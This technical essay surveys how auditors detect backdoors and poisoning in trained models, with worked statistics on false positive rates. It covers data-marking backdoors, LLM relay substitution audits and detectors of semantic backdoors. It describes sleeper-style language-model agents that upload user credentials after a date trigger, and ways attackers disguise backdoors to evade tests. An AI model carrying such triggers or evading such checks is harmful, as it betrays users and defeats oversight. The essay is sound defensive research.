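An auditor can refute a claim of differential privacy by training models on two slightly different datasets and telling them apart better than the claimed ε allows. Jagielski and colleagues do this as follows:

1. Make a poisoned copy of a dataset by replacing k of its examples, where k is between 1 and 8.
2. Train 500 models on each version, measure them on the poisoned input, and choose the threshold that gives the strongest evidence against the guarantee.
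3. Train 500 new models on each version and label each one "Backdoored" or "Not Backdoored".
4. Compare the true and false positive rates. If training is ε-differentially private, the true positive rate can be at most $e^{k\varepsilon}$ times the false positive rate, so the measured rates give a minimum for ε.

The new models in step 3 matter because a threshold always looks better on the models used to choose it.

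Their first backdoor was a white square in the corner of pictures of clothes. It barely worked, because differentially private training clips gradients, which limits how much any one example can change the weights in a single step. They then designed a poisoned input that points in the direction along which the training data vary least. Ordinary training changes a model little in that direction, so clean models are similar there and a small change caused by the poisoning is easier to detect. To test for this backdoor, they took the model's score for the planted label on the poisoned input, subtracted its score for that label on a blank input, and compared the difference with a threshold.

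Tramèr and colleagues used their 200,000 models to check a training method that claimed ε = 0.21. Under that guarantee, the true positive rate could be at most about 1.23 times the false positive rate. They measured a ratio of 28. They traced the problem to a bug in the code, which added too little noise because it divided by the batch size one time too many. A thousand models would have been enough to reject the claim with 99% confidence.

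An auditor can therefore use a test that misses 95% of poisoned models to prove that a training method is faulty, because the evidence adds up over many models. Someone who has downloaded a single suspect model cannot accumulate evidence this way. *A General Framework for Auditing Differentially Private Machine Learning* (2022) argues that relying on a threshold for one number, such as the loss on one poisoned point, is also a problem for auditors, because it severely limits which other learning algorithms they can audit.

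### Probing with ordinary inputs

A tester can measure the suspect model's loss on ordinary inputs without knowing anything about a possible trigger. Attackers design backdoors to evade this check. Jin, Wen and colleagues (2024) write in *A Survey of Trojan Attacks and Defenses to Deep Neural Networks* that a backdoor differs from older attacks that only reduce accuracy because it leaves performance on clean inputs unchanged.

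Goto, Ashizawa and colleagues (2023), in *Do Backdoors Assist Membership Inference Attacks?*, studied how backdoors affect the losses on clean images. Earlier work had shown that an attacker can make membership inference much easier by poisoning the training data, but that this lowers the model's accuracy. They wanted to know whether a backdoor could do the same without lowering accuracy. They trained CIFAR-10 classifiers on 25,000 clean images plus 250 poisoned ones, each included between 1 and 16 times, and attacked them with the method of Carlini and colleagues. The table gives the results with one copy of each poisoned image. Truth Serum is the earlier poisoning attack, which has no trigger, and the other four are backdoors.

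| Attack on the training data | Accuracy on clean images | Triggered images given the attacker's label | AUC of membership inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.9% | – | 0.60 |
| BadNets | 90.9% | 94.7% | 0.57 |
| TaCT | 90.8% | 80.5% | 0.52 |
| Truth Serum | 85.9% | – | 0.92 |
| LIRA | 43.5% | 16.5% | 0.50 |
| IBD | 71.2% | 15.8% | 0.60 |

Truth Serum separated the losses of members and non-members. With BadNets and TaCT, the two backdoors that worked, the two loss distributions still overlapped, and membership inference became slightly harder. LIRA (a backdoor method unrelated to LiRA) and IBD separated the losses, but they ruined the classifier, and their triggers mostly failed. Both methods need about as many triggered images as clean ones, but Goto and colleagues used at most 4,000. We can therefore infer little from these two rows about what a working LIRA or IBD backdoor would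 do.

This evidence is indirect for testing whole models. Goto and colleagues compared members with non-members within each model, but a tester needs to compare clean models with backdoored ones. The accuracy column is closer to that comparison, and it shows the BadNets model's accuracy differing from the clean model's by less than 0.1 percentage points.

Attacks meant to ruin a model are much easier to notice. In *Generative Poisoning Attack Method Against Neural Networks*, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2017) generated poisoned images that reduced a digit classifier's accuracy from 96.8% to between 9% and 17%, and raised its average loss on normal digits above 12. Anyone who tested the finished model on ordinary digits would see this. For models that keep learning from incoming data, they propose a way to catch the attack earlier. The owner computes the loss on each new training example and records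 a warning if it exceeds a threshold. After enough warnings, the owner checks the model's accuracy on validation data and raises an alarm if it is abnormal. On MNIST, the smallest loss on a poisoned input was clearly larger than the largest loss on a normal one.

This defence would probably let a backdoor through. A stop sign labelled "speed limit" has a high loss when it first arrives, so it would trigger warnings. But the model would then pass the accuracy check, after which Yang and colleagues' procedure clears the warnings and continues.

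### Variation between training runs

Honest training runs start from different random weights and go through the examples in different orders, so each ends with a slightly different average loss. This makes it hard for a tester to detect a tiny change in the average loss, even by measuring many inputs.

Take an invented case. Clean models of some kind have an average loss of 0.300 on ordinary inputs, with a standard deviation of 0.010 between training runs. A backdoor adds 0.005. If the averages follow a Gaussian distribution, a tester who accepts a false positive rate of 5% flags every model above 0.300 + 1.645 × 0.010 = 0.316. Backdoored models are centred on 0.305 and vary just as much, so the share of them above the threshold is:

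$$1 - \Phi\left(1.645 - \frac{0.005}{0.010}\right) = 1 - \Phi(1.145) \approx 0.13$$

The test catches about 13% of backdoored models, while flagging models at random would catch 5%. If one model in 100 is backdoored, only about 2.5% of the models the test flags will be backdoored.

This calculation assumes that the tester knows each model's average loss exactly, as if the probe set were unlimited. With a finite probe set, the choice of inputs adds noise. Suppose that losses on individual inputs have a standard deviation of 0.8 and that the tester draws new inputs for each model:

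| Inputs in the probe set | Standard deviation of the measured average | Backdoored models detected |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.0272 | 7.2% |
| 10,000 | 0.0128 | 10.5% |
| 100,000 | 0.0103 | 12.3% |
| Unlimited | 0.0100 | 12.6% |

Averaging over more inputs removes the noise from the choice of inputs, and using the same inputs for every model removes much of it. Neither reduces the variation between runs, which still limits how accurately models can be classified.

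For a tester to catch 95% of backdoored models at the same false positive rate, the backdoor would have to raise the loss by 3.3 standard deviations, or 0.033. Alternatively, the tester could average the loss over 44 models that the same attacker had trained independently with the same backdoor, which is essentially what privacy auditors do. A tester with only one model needs a measurement that varies less among clean models or that the backdoor changes more. For Gu and colleagues' network with the bomb trigger, for example, accuracy on speed-limit signs alone would have been more revealing than overall accuracy. But trying many such measurements also produces more false alarms.

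Jagielski and colleagues showed how much variation between runs can matter. They trained small networks to tell T-shirts from trousers, using gradient clipping but no added noise, and varied how random the starting weights were. The last column gives the lower bound on ε that the audit established. This bound is higher when the test is better at separating poisoned models from clean ones, and the highest bound the audit can establish with 500 models of each kind is 4.54.

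| Spread of the starting weights | Minimum for ε |
|---|---|
| None (every run starts from the same weights) | 4.54 |
| Half the usual spread | 0.95 |
| Usual spread | 0.42 |
| Twice the usual spread | 0.09 |

The test made no mistakes when the models had identical starting weights, but the same kind of poisoning was much harder to detect with ordinary random starting weights, even though Jagielski and colleagues measured the models on the poisoned input itself. They replaced at most eight of 6,000 examples. Training accuracy was between 96% and 98% throughout, so it did not reveal the difference.

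### Probing with the trigger

Most backdoors have a much stronger effect than this on inputs that carry the trigger. In Gu and colleagues' backdoored network, the photograph of the stop sign with the Post-it note had a loss of about 0.05 when scored against the label "speed limit". A clean network that gives "speed limit" a probability of 1% has a loss of 4.6 on the same photograph.

Variation between runs matters far less with a gap this large. Suppose clean models have an average loss of 5.0 on triggered inputs, scored against the target, with a standard deviation of 0.5 between runs, 50 times that of the earlier case. A threshold of 3.8 still gives a false positive rate of only 1%, and a backdoored model with an average loss of 0.2 falls far below it.

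The tester has to know the trigger and the target label, and should leave out inputs that really belong to the target class, because any good model has a low loss on those. Someone searching for an attacker's backdoor usually doesn't know the trigger or the target label, but whoever planted it does. Several researchers have used planted backdoors as a way to prove that a model was trained on particular data.

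### Marking data with a backdoor

*Membership Inference via Backdooring* (Hu, Salcic and colleagues, 2022) describes a method for a person who publishes data online and later suspects that a company trained a classifier on it. Before publishing, the owner stamps a faint trigger on a few examples and changes their labels to a target class. A company that trains on these examples gives its model a backdoor. The owner then sends the model new inputs with the trigger and counts how many it assigns to the target class.

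The owner needs only predicted labels to count how many inputs the model assigns to the target. This count is still a crude measure of loss, because the share of inputs assigned to the target equals one minus the average 0–1 loss when the target is treated as the correct label.

Hu and colleagues use a hypothesis test to decide how high the share must be. The null hypothesis is that the model assigns triggered inputs to the target with a probability of at most β = 1/K, where K is the number of classes. If the owner sends m inputs and the model assigns a share α of them to the target, the owner rejects the null hypothesis when:

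$$\sqrt{m-1}\,(\alpha-\beta) > t\sqrt{\alpha(1-\alpha)}$$

Here t comes from Student's t distribution and is 1.70 for 30 queries at 95% confidence. On CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, the share must exceed 23.3%. Seven hits out of 30 fall just short, so the owner needs eight. A clean model whose answers were independent, each with a 10% chance of being the target, would produce eight or more hits only about 0.8% of the time, so the test is stricter than its nominal 5% false-positive rate.

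Hu and colleagues tried this on CIFAR-10, on records of the places people visited, and on shopping records:

| Data | Marked training examples | Share needed | Share, trained on marked data | Share, trained without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (10 classes) | 50 of 50,000 (0.1%) | 23.3% | 39.6% | 9.9% |
| Location-30 (30 classes) | 8 of 4,008 (0.2%) | 14.1% | 68.9% | 0.9% |
| Purchase-100 (100 classes) | 157 of 157,859 (0.1%) | 10.7% | 87.2% | 0.1% |

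All three models trained on marked data exceeded the threshold. At a true rate of 39.6%, an owner with 30 queries would succeed about 95% of the time. On CIFAR-10, the rate ranged from 26.6% to 56.6% depending on which of five randomly chosen classes was the target. At 26.6%, the owner would succeed only slightly more than half the time. The method failed when the trigger was a square of 2 × 2 pixels instead of 3 × 3, with a rate of 0.5%.

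Changing the labels makes the marked examples easier to spot. *Hide in Plain Sight* (2024) combines the same kind of statistical test with a clean-label backdoor, which leaves the labels unchanged.

A weakness of the test is its assumption, stated by Hu and colleagues, that clean models choose the target far less often than 1/K. This is true of their location and shopping classifiers, but on CIFAR-10 the rate was 9.9%, practically equal to 1/K. A particular clean model could also have a quirk, such as classifying most images with a pale corner as "cat". If "cat" were the owner's target, the model would fail the test however many queries the owner sent, because its answers to similar inputs are not independent. The owner could measure this variation between models on a pool of clean models, if one were available.

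### Random targets and an exact false positive rate

Cheng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *DyePack*, avoid the need for clean models by choosing the targets at random. Their method is for people who publish benchmarks for language models and want to know whether a model has trained on the test questions. It works as follows:

1. The publisher writes B trigger phrases, such as "Trust your intuition-select one!", and randomly picks one of the K answer options as the target for each phrase.
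2. The publisher adds questions containing these phrases to the benchmark, with the target given as the correct answer, and releases it.
3. To check a model, the publisher asks it the questions with each phrase and notes which option it chooses most often.
4. The publisher counts the phrases for which that option is the target.

A clean model may have any quirks at all. It may choose option A whenever it is unsure, or respond oddly to one of the phrases. But its favourite option for each phrase doesn't depend on the publisher's random choices, so each target matches it with a probability of exactly 1/K, independently of the others. The number of matches therefore follows a binomial distribution, and the probability of at least τ matches is:

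$$\sum_{i=\tau}^{B}\binom{B}{i}\left(\frac{1}{K}\right)^i\left(1-\frac{1}{K}\right)^{B-i}$$

With eight phrases and ten options, this gives:

| Matches required | False positive rate |
|---|---|
| 1 or more | 57% |
| 2 or more | 19% |
| 3 or more | 3.8% |
| 4 or more | 0.50% |
| 7 or more | 0.000073% |
| All 8 | 0.000001% |

The paper reports 5.02% for four matches out of eight, but its formula gives 0.50%. With only one phrase, the false positive rate could not be lower than 10%, no matter how many questions contained that phrase.

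Cheng and colleagues fine-tuned five open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters for one pass on the marked test sets, in which one question in ten carried a trigger phrase. On part of MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark with ten options, the models matched none or one of the eight targets before this training and seven or eight after it. The difference was just as clear on Big-Bench-Hard, which the researchers divided into seven answer options.

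They also adapted the method to open-ended instructions from the Alpaca dataset, where the targets were opening phrases such as "Thank you for your question!". After training, four of the models matched all eight targets. Llama-2 matched only four, so a publisher who required at least five matches would have missed it.

The false positive rate applies to each clean model separately. If a publisher checks 1,000 clean models and flags those with four or more matches, it will wrongly flag about five on average. The true positive rate has no such guarantee, because it depends on how well the backdoor survives training, and Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that a developer may be able to remove the backdoor. The false positive calculation works only for targets that the tester drew at random before the model was trained, so it does not extend to a backdoor that an attacker planted.

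## Comparing a suspect model with clean ones

A tester who doesn't know the trigger can compare the suspect model with models they trust, ideally the exact original. If they don't have the original, they may be able to train clean models with the same data and recipe. Even a tester without the data may know a little about it, such as how common each class was.

### With the exact original

If the tester has both the suspect's weights and the original's, comparing the two files shows whether anything has changed. This isn't possible when the model runs on someone else's computers. *VerIDeep* (He, Zhang and Lee, 2018) considers a customer who uploads a classifier to a cloud service and keeps a copy. A dishonest service could alter the model, or replace it with a cheaper one, and still send back the original file on request. So the customer can only query the service and compare its answers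 with the copy's.

Most ordinary inputs are useless for this comparison. Suppose that tampering raises a two-class model's logit by 0.1 on every input. Where the logit was 6, the probability rises from 0.9975 to 0.9978. Where it was 0, the probability rises from 0.500 to 0.525, about a hundred times as much. If the service returns only labels, the customer sees a difference only when an input is close enough to the boundary between two classes for its label to flip.

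He and colleagues therefore search for inputs that react strongly to small changes in the weights. If the weights $W$ change by a small amount $\Delta W$, the model's i-th output changes by roughly its gradient with respect to the weights, multiplied by $\Delta W$. The customer doesn't know $\Delta W$, so they look for an input $x$ on which the gradients are large overall:

$$S(x) = \sum_i \left\lVert \frac{\partial f_i(W,x)}{\partial W} \right\rVert^2$$

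He and colleagues start from an ordinary image and adjust its pixels step by step to increase $S$, stopping before the image looks unusual, since the service might otherwise recognise the test. Even when $S$ is large, some weight changes may not affect the output, because the effect also depends on the direction of $\Delta W$. For example, changing the weights leading out of an inactive neuron has no effect. They therefore generate many images and select a few that together activate as many neurons as possible.

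With fewer than ten such images, the customer detected more than 99% of the changes, even when they saw only the model's top label. The changes included a backdoor in a face-recognition model, poisoned traffic-sign classifiers and a compressed image classifier. *TamperNN* (2019) similarly uses "markers", which are inputs whose predicted class is likely to change if someone alters the model.

These checks can be very strict because an untouched classifier should give the same answers as the copy. Both come from the same training run, so the tester doesn't have to allow for variation between runs. But the checks show only that the model has changed, so they can't distinguish an attacker planting a backdoor from a service compressing the model to save storage.

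### When the answers are random

Language models usually choose their words at random according to the predicted probabilities, so even an unchanged model can answer the same question in different ways. A tester then has to compare two distributions of answers. Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, do this for relays, which resell access to other companies' language models. A relay could charge for an expensive model and serve a cheaper one, or a version that someone has maliciously fine-tuned. The audit has five steps:

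1. Write five questions with a limited set of answers, such as letters, numbers or colours.
2. Ask the model's official service each question 1,000 times and count the answers, with unusable ones in a category of their own.
3. Ask the relay each question 50 times.
4. For each question, use a chi-squared test to calculate a p-value, the probability of a difference at least this large if both services had the same answer probabilities.
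5. Combine the five p-values into one, and report a mismatch if the result is 0.05 or less.

Here are invented counts for a question that asks for a random number from 1 to 10. The last column shows how many of the relay's 50 answers would fall in each category if both services followed the pooled frequencies.

| Answer | Official service | Relay | Expected from the relay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 600 | 20 | 29.5 |
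| 3 | 250 | 18 | 12.8 |
| Anything else | 150 | 12 | 7.7 |

The chi-squared statistic is the sum of (observed − expected)²/expected over all six counts, including the official service's. It is 7.98, which gives a p-value of 0.018 with three categories.

To combine the p-values, Miao and colleagues use the Cauchy combination test:

$$T = \frac{1}{5}\sum_{j=1}^{5}\tan\left[\pi\left(\tfrac{1}{2}-p_j\right)\right], \qquad p = \frac{1}{2} - \frac{\arctan T}{\pi}$$

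The tangent turns a very small p-value into a very large number and a p-value near 0.5 into a number near zero. If the p-values for the other four questions are 0.3, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.7, the combined p-value is 0.09, so the audit does not report a mismatch. If the first question's p-value were 0.001 instead, the combined value would be 0.005. Four uninformative questions thus multiply a small p-value by about five, so the audit can still report a mismatch when one p-value is very small.

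Miao and colleagues tested the audit on 16 models, including GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, by substituting each one for each of the others. The average p-value was mostly between 0.0001 and 0.001 when a different model answered, and it was between 0.5 and 0.6 when the right model did. The hardest substitution to detect was Tencent's Hy3 in place of GLM-5.3, with an average p-value of 0.005. An audit cost between $0.003 and $0.048 for the four models they priced, plus at most $0.96 to collect the official answers once.

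For the same four models, the audit was right more than 99.5% of the time. This figure is an average over 16 models that might be answering, only one of which is correct, so the false positive rate could still be as high as 8%.

Once the audit has found a mismatch, the tester can identify the substitute by computing a loss for each candidate model. The loss is the total negative log probability of the relay's answers under that candidate's recorded answer frequencies, and the tester picks the candidate with the lowest loss. In simulations with 15 candidates, this identified the right model 98% of the time with five answers per question, and almost always with 30.

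The audit also reacts to harmless changes. Miao and colleagues kept the right model behind the relay and changed only its settings. Under minor changes, such as adding a neutral instruction or slightly altering the randomness, Claude Sonnet 5.5 still passed at least 69% of audits, but the other three models often failed under some of them. Instructions such as answering in lower case made DeepSeek Flash fail at least 99% of the time. A mismatch is therefore evidence that something differs, but the tester still has to find the cause. Miao and colleagues did not test the audit on a backdoored copy of the right model, which might well answer the five neutral questions as the original does.

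### With the data and training recipe

A tester who has no clean original to compare with the suspect model may be able to make substitutes for it. Berta, Danner and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Semantic Backdoors in a Mystery Shopping Scenario*, imagine a consumer protection authority that poses as a customer. It sends a training company a dataset and a training recipe, and gets back an image classifier. The company may have added a semantic backdoor, whose trigger is a natural kind of content rather than a fixed pattern. For example, the classifier might label pictures of fruit as "horse".

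The authority can't just train the model again and look for differences, because honest training runs also differ. It therefore measures how much they differ:

1. Train 14 clean models with the company's recipe, changing only the random seed.
2. Train 14 poisoned models. For each one, pick a class at random and add unrelated images under its label.
3. Run two models on the same probe set, measure how far apart their outputs are on each input, and summarise the results as one distance between the two models.
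4. Give every model a score, which is its median distance from the clean models, leaving out the model itself.
5. Choose the threshold that best separates the clean models in the pool from the poisoned ones.
6. Flag the company's model if its score is above the threshold.

Because the score is the median distance, one odd clean model has little influence on it. If a suspect's distances from five clean models are 0.09, 0.11, 0.12, 0.13 and 0.40, its score is 0.12. The poisoned models are used only to set the threshold. Their backdoors will rarely match the company's, but a semantic backdoor tends to have side effects beyond its trigger. For example, many of the poisoned classifiers also put other unfamiliar images into the poisoned class.

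For step 5, Berta and colleagues use Youden's J:

$$J = \text{TPR} + \text{TNR} - 1 = \text{TPR} - \text{FPR}$$

The true negative rate (TNR) is the share of clean models that pass. J is the membership advantage calculated for models instead of examples. With equal numbers of clean and poisoned models, the share of correct decisions is (J + 1)/2.

Suppose that a small pool has these scores:

- Clean models: 0.10, 0.11, 0.12, 0.14, 0.19
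- Poisoned models: 0.15, 0.21, 0.24, 0.26, 0.30

| Flag if the score is above | True positive rate | False positive rate | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.115 | 100% | 60% | 0.4 |
| 0.145 | 100% | 20% | 0.8 |
| 0.17 | 80% | 20% | 0.6 |
| 0.20 | 80% | 0% | 0.8 |
| 0.25 | 40% | 0% | 0.4 |

Two thresholds tie for the highest J. Berta and colleagues choose the higher one in such cases, so the authority would use 0.20.

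### Which distance and which inputs

Berta and colleagues compared five ways to measure the distance between two models on one input. The closest to a loss test is cross-entropy, which is the loss of one model when the other model's probabilities serve as the correct answer. The others were the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the cosine distance between the two lists of probabilities, a check of whether the predicted labels differ, and the cosine distance between logits. Here the logits $z$ are the raw scores for all the classes, before the network converts them into probabilities:

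$$\text{distance} = 1 - \frac{z_1 \cdot z_2}{\lVert z_1\rVert\,\lVert z_2\rVert}$$

This last distance was the most reliable over the two main datasets. It is zero whenever the two sets of scores are in the same proportions, so a model doesn't look different merely because it is uniformly more confident. For summarising the distances over a probe set, the standard deviation worked better overall than the mean, median or maximum. That makes sense if a backdoor changes a model's outputs a lot on a few inputs and hardly at all on the rest.

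The table gives J for five probe sets, using these two choices. Imagenette is a set of larger photographs in ten classes. Adversarial training teaches a network to classify images correctly even after someone has slightly altered them to cause errors. The authority can include it in the recipe.

| Probe set | CIFAR-10, ordinary training | CIFAR-10, adversarial training | Imagenette, ordinary training | Imagenette, adversarial training |
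|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test images | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.86 | 1.00 |
| Test images altered to raise the loss | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| Images generated from the suspect | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| Training images | 0.79 | 0.93 | 0.71 | 0.64 |
| Random noise | 0.79 | 0.64 | 0.50 | 0.29 |

A J of 0.86 means the test classified 26 of the 28 models correctly, with the threshold for each model set from the other 27. Test images worked at least as well as training images in every column, perhaps because training pushes all the models towards the same answers on the training images. K-Arm, an existing detector that searches for small trigger patterns, scored 0.36 in the first column and zero or slightly below in the other three, probably because these backdoors don't have such patterns.

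These results are promising, but Berta and colleagues chose the distance and the summary based on results from the same pools, so the table somewhat overstates the method's performance. The method worked well with other network designs on CIFAR-10, where test images gave a J of 0.86 to 1.00. It was less consistent on other data. For a classifier of 100 people's faces, J was 0.71 with training images, 0.50 with test images and 0.07 with generated images. An authority would have to experiment to find the best probe set for its own task.

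The generated images help most when the company knows about the test. The authority makes them by searching for images that the suspect model confidently assigns to a class but that look unlike that class in the network's internal representation. In one poisoned model, the search for "horse" produced pictures resembling fruit. Berta and colleagues then let the company disguise its backdoor by training the poisoned model to match a clean model's logits on clean images. On a mixture of ordinary and disguised backdoors, J was 0.48 with test images and 0.72 with generated ones, even with 180 models in the reference pool.

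Building the pool takes about a hundred times as much compute as training one model, partly because adversarial training is slow. The authority has to build the pool only once, and can use it to test any number of companies as long as the task stays secret.

### Learning the difference from shadow models

A tester can train a classifier to recognise backdoored models instead of choosing a distance by hand. *Detecting AI Trojans Using Meta Neural Analysis* calls this approach Meta Neural Trojan Detection. The tester trains many clean shadow models and many poisoned ones, drawing the details of each attack at random from a broad range. The tester then runs the same ten queries on every shadow model and trains the classifier to tell clean from poisoned models by their output probabilities.

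The queries start out random. The tester then tunes them and the classifier together by gradient descent to separate the two groups of models. The inputs in *VerIDeep* have a similar purpose, but they are meant to detect any change to a single model.

The method averaged an AUC of 0.97 across image, speech, tabular and text tasks. It also detected types of attack that were not used on the shadow models. Against attackers who know the whole system, a version that picks part of the classifier at random at test time still reached about 0.90. A classifier trained only on clean models, which flags any model unlike them, worked well in some cases and failed in others, so the poisoned shadow models are sometimes essential.

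The tester needs much less access and data here than the consumer authority does. Black-box access is enough, and the clean dataset can be just 2% of the size of the suspect's training set, because the shadow models can be far less accurate than the suspect. The drawback is computing time. Berta and colleagues' method needs a pool of 28 models, and two similar methods they reviewed need pools of more than 1,000. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) finds that auditors can sometimes substitute one of these resources for another, though none of its three case studies involves backdoors.

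A learned detector also depends on its training examples. One of the two methods, ULP, scored a J of only 0.28 on the mixture of ordinary and disguised backdoors. Berta and colleagues point out that ULP assumes the suspect's trigger is among those it trained on, which was not true there. With 180 models, it also had far fewer training examples than it needs.

### With only the class frequencies

Some developers publish how many examples of each class a model trained on, but not the examples. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Backdoors in Object Detection via Pre-NMS Prediction Distribution Shift*, show that these counts can be enough to check for a backdoor in an object detector, a model that finds and labels the objects in a picture. An object detector first proposes many overlapping candidates and then discards most of them. DistScan, the paper's method, counts the candidates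 in each class before the detector discards any.

A clean detector learns how common each class is, so the class frequencies of its candidates resemble those in the training data. A backdoor can distort these frequencies, even on pictures without the trigger. For example, if the trigger makes the detector label everything as "car", the detector may also propose too many cars on ordinary pictures. The tester runs the detector on a few hundred clean pictures, keeps the candidates with a confidence of at least 0.0005, and compares their class frequencies with the published ones.

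The comparison uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence. If $P$ and $Q$ are the two sets of frequencies and $M$ is their average, then:

$$\text{JS}(P,Q) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_c P_c \ln\frac{P_c}{M_c} + \frac{1}{2}\sum_c Q_c \ln\frac{Q_c}{M_c}$$

The first sum is the extra average loss from predicting classes with the frequencies $M$ instead of the true frequencies $P$, and the second is the same for $Q$. If the training objects were 50% people, 30% cars and 20% dogs, a detector whose candidates are 49% people, 30% cars and 21% dogs has a divergence of 0.00009. A detector with 40%, 30% and 30% has a divergence of 0.0078, about 90 times as much.

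Wang and colleagues tested DistScan on 288 detectors, covering two designs (YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN) and two datasets (Pascal VOC, with 20 kinds of objects, and COCO, with 80). In all the attacks, the trigger affects the whole picture. Each AUC in the table is calculated from 18 backdoored detectors and 18 clean ones.

| Effect of the trigger | YOLOv5, VOC | Faster R-CNN, VOC | YOLOv5, COCO | Faster R-CNN, COCO |
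|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects appear from nowhere | 1.00 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.91 |
| Objects disappear | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| Objects get the attacker's label | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.92 | 1.00 |

The average accuracy was 97.0%. One of the rival methods in the paper is called MIA, short for "module inconsistency analysis", and is unrelated to membership inference. It checks for disagreement between two parts of a detector and works only on designs like Faster R-CNN. Its AUC ranged from 0.00 to 0.91. An AUC of 0.00 means every backdoored detector scored lower than every clean one, so the score separated the groups perfectly but in the wrong direction.

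DistScan can detect backdoors from a model's behavior on ordinary inputs, where they usually leave no trace. It seems to work because it counts low-confidence candidate predictions, which never reach the final output and so don't affect the model's usual accuracy figures. When Wang and colleagues kept only candidates with a confidence of at least 0.05, DistScan's accuracy at detecting backdoors fell from 96.3% to 71.3% for Faster R-CNN on VOC.

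The test is sensitive to other settings too. For Faster R-CNN, the pictures have to be cropped to single objects, and with whole pictures the accuracy on VOC was only 67.6%. The 97.0% is also optimistic because Wang and colleagues set each threshold to give the highest accuracy on the same models they were testing. On 360 further detectors, with other attacks and designs, the average AUC was 0.87. This is better than the rival methods, but the scores of clean and backdoored detectors still overlapped considerably.

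### Why clean models look suspicious

All these tests can raise false alarms when a clean model differs from the reference models for a harmless reason, such as a different learning rate, which sets how far the weights move at each training step. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) looks for backdoors in small fine-tuned language models by examining how their weights differ from the base model's. For each token, Khilar measures how strongly the change in weights acts on it and how unusual that strength is compared with clean fine-tuned models. A model counts as backdoored if its most unusual token scores above a threshold.

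This produced no false alarms as long as all the clean models had the same training recipe. In a later experiment, it flagged two of six clean models, both trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate. They scored 1.05 and 1.06 times the threshold. Khilar then rescaled each model's weight changes to the typical size for clean models before comparing them. This removed both false alarms, and the test still caught every backdoored model in that experiment. But even with no false alarms among six clean models, the actual false positive rate could be as high as 39% (at 95% confidence).

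The test of Berta and colleagues would also flag a company that trained for fewer steps than agreed. They don't see this as much of a flaw in a consumer test, since the customer loses out either way. It matters more if the authority plans to accuse the company of planting a backdoor.

Fine-tuning on harmless data also moves a model's weights, so the size of the movement is informative only when compared with that of clean models. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned language models that carry out software tasks by running commands. The poisoned versions behave normally until the system date reaches 2026, and then also upload the user's credentials. For each version, they measured how far the weights had moved from the base model using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, which is the largest gap between the cumulative distributions of two sets of weights. They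 took the highest value over all the blocks of weights in the model.

| Base model | Harmless fine-tuning | Poisoned fine-tuning | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.0030 | 0.0067 | 2.20 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.0280 | 0.0410 | 1.46 |

The poisoned version moved further in both cases. But the harmless version of the larger model moved four times as far as the poisoned version of the smaller one, so no single threshold would work for both. The comparison is informative only because the harmless versions were trained with the same recipe on the same conversations, minus the poisoned half. A tester with a downloaded model would have to reconstruct the recipe and the conversations, and Pallakonda and colleagues note that the published description of the recipe may be false. They also appear to have trained only one harmless version of each model, which isn't enough to tell whether a ratio of 1.46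 is outside the normal variation between training runs.

Internal activations gave an even weaker signal. On 500 prompts without the trigger, the poisoned versions' activations differed from the base model's only 1.04 and 1.20 times as much as the harmless versions' did.

A backdoor test can also raise a false alarm by finding a real weakness that nobody planted. TrojAI was a research programme on backdoor detection run by IARPA, which funds research for the US intelligence agencies. Its final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), describes "natural Trojans", which arise when a model learns a misleading shortcut from data that nobody has tampered with. If nearly all the cows in the training photographs stand on grass, for example, the model may come to treat grass as a sign of a cow. An attacker who discovers the shortcut can exploit it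 like a planted trigger.

The clean classifiers of Berta and colleagues also had such weaknesses, putting many more unfamiliar images in some classes than in others. When they built their poisoned models, they did not use as a trigger the kind of image that a clean model was already most likely to put in the chosen class. An attacker would gain little from planting that backdoor, but leaving it out means their results don't cover the case where natural and planted triggers are hardest to tell apart.

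Reese and colleagues report that methods based on weights work best on small models for which reference models are available, and much less well on large, complex ones. Detectors that work in one field, such as image recognition, often fail in another, such as language. A tester therefore can't assume that a false positive rate measured on one kind of model applies to another.

### When tampered models are rare

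False alarms matter more when few models are backdoored, just as they do in membership inference when members are rare. Suppose that a site hosts 100,000 models and that 1 in 1,000 has been tampered with. A test that detects 90% of tampered models and wrongly flags 1% of clean ones gives these results:

| | Models | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Tampered with | 100 | 90 |
| Clean | 99,900 | 999 |
| Total | 100,000 | 1,089 |

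Only 90 of the 1,089 flagged models, or about 8%, have a backdoor. The next table gives this share for other false positive rates and proportions of tampered models, with the detection rate kept at 90%.

| Share of models tampered with | 10% false positives | 1% false positives | 0.1% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 50% | 91% | 99% |
| 1 in 100 | 8% | 48% | 90% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.9% | 8% | 47% |

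Youden's J doesn't account for how rare backdoored models are. In the small pool above, the thresholds 0.145 and 0.20 both have a J of 0.8, but the first wrongly flags 20% of clean models and the second flags none. If 1 in 1,000 models is backdoored and those rates hold, about 0.5% of the models flagged at 0.145 will be backdoored, compared with all of those flagged at 0.20. A tester who expects few backdoored models should therefore limit the false positive rate first, then catch as many of them as possible. Berta and colleagues say that an authority could replace J with a measure that suits its priorities.

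Showing that a false positive rate is low takes many clean models. A test that wrongly flags none of 14 clean models, the number in Berta and colleagues' pools, could still have a false positive rate of up to 19% (again at 95% confidence). With the 18 clean models in each DistScan comparison, the limit is 15%. A tester would need about 300 clean models with no false alarms to show that the rate is below 1%, and about 3,000 to show that it is below 0.1%. Training that many is affordable for small image classifiers but not for large language models.

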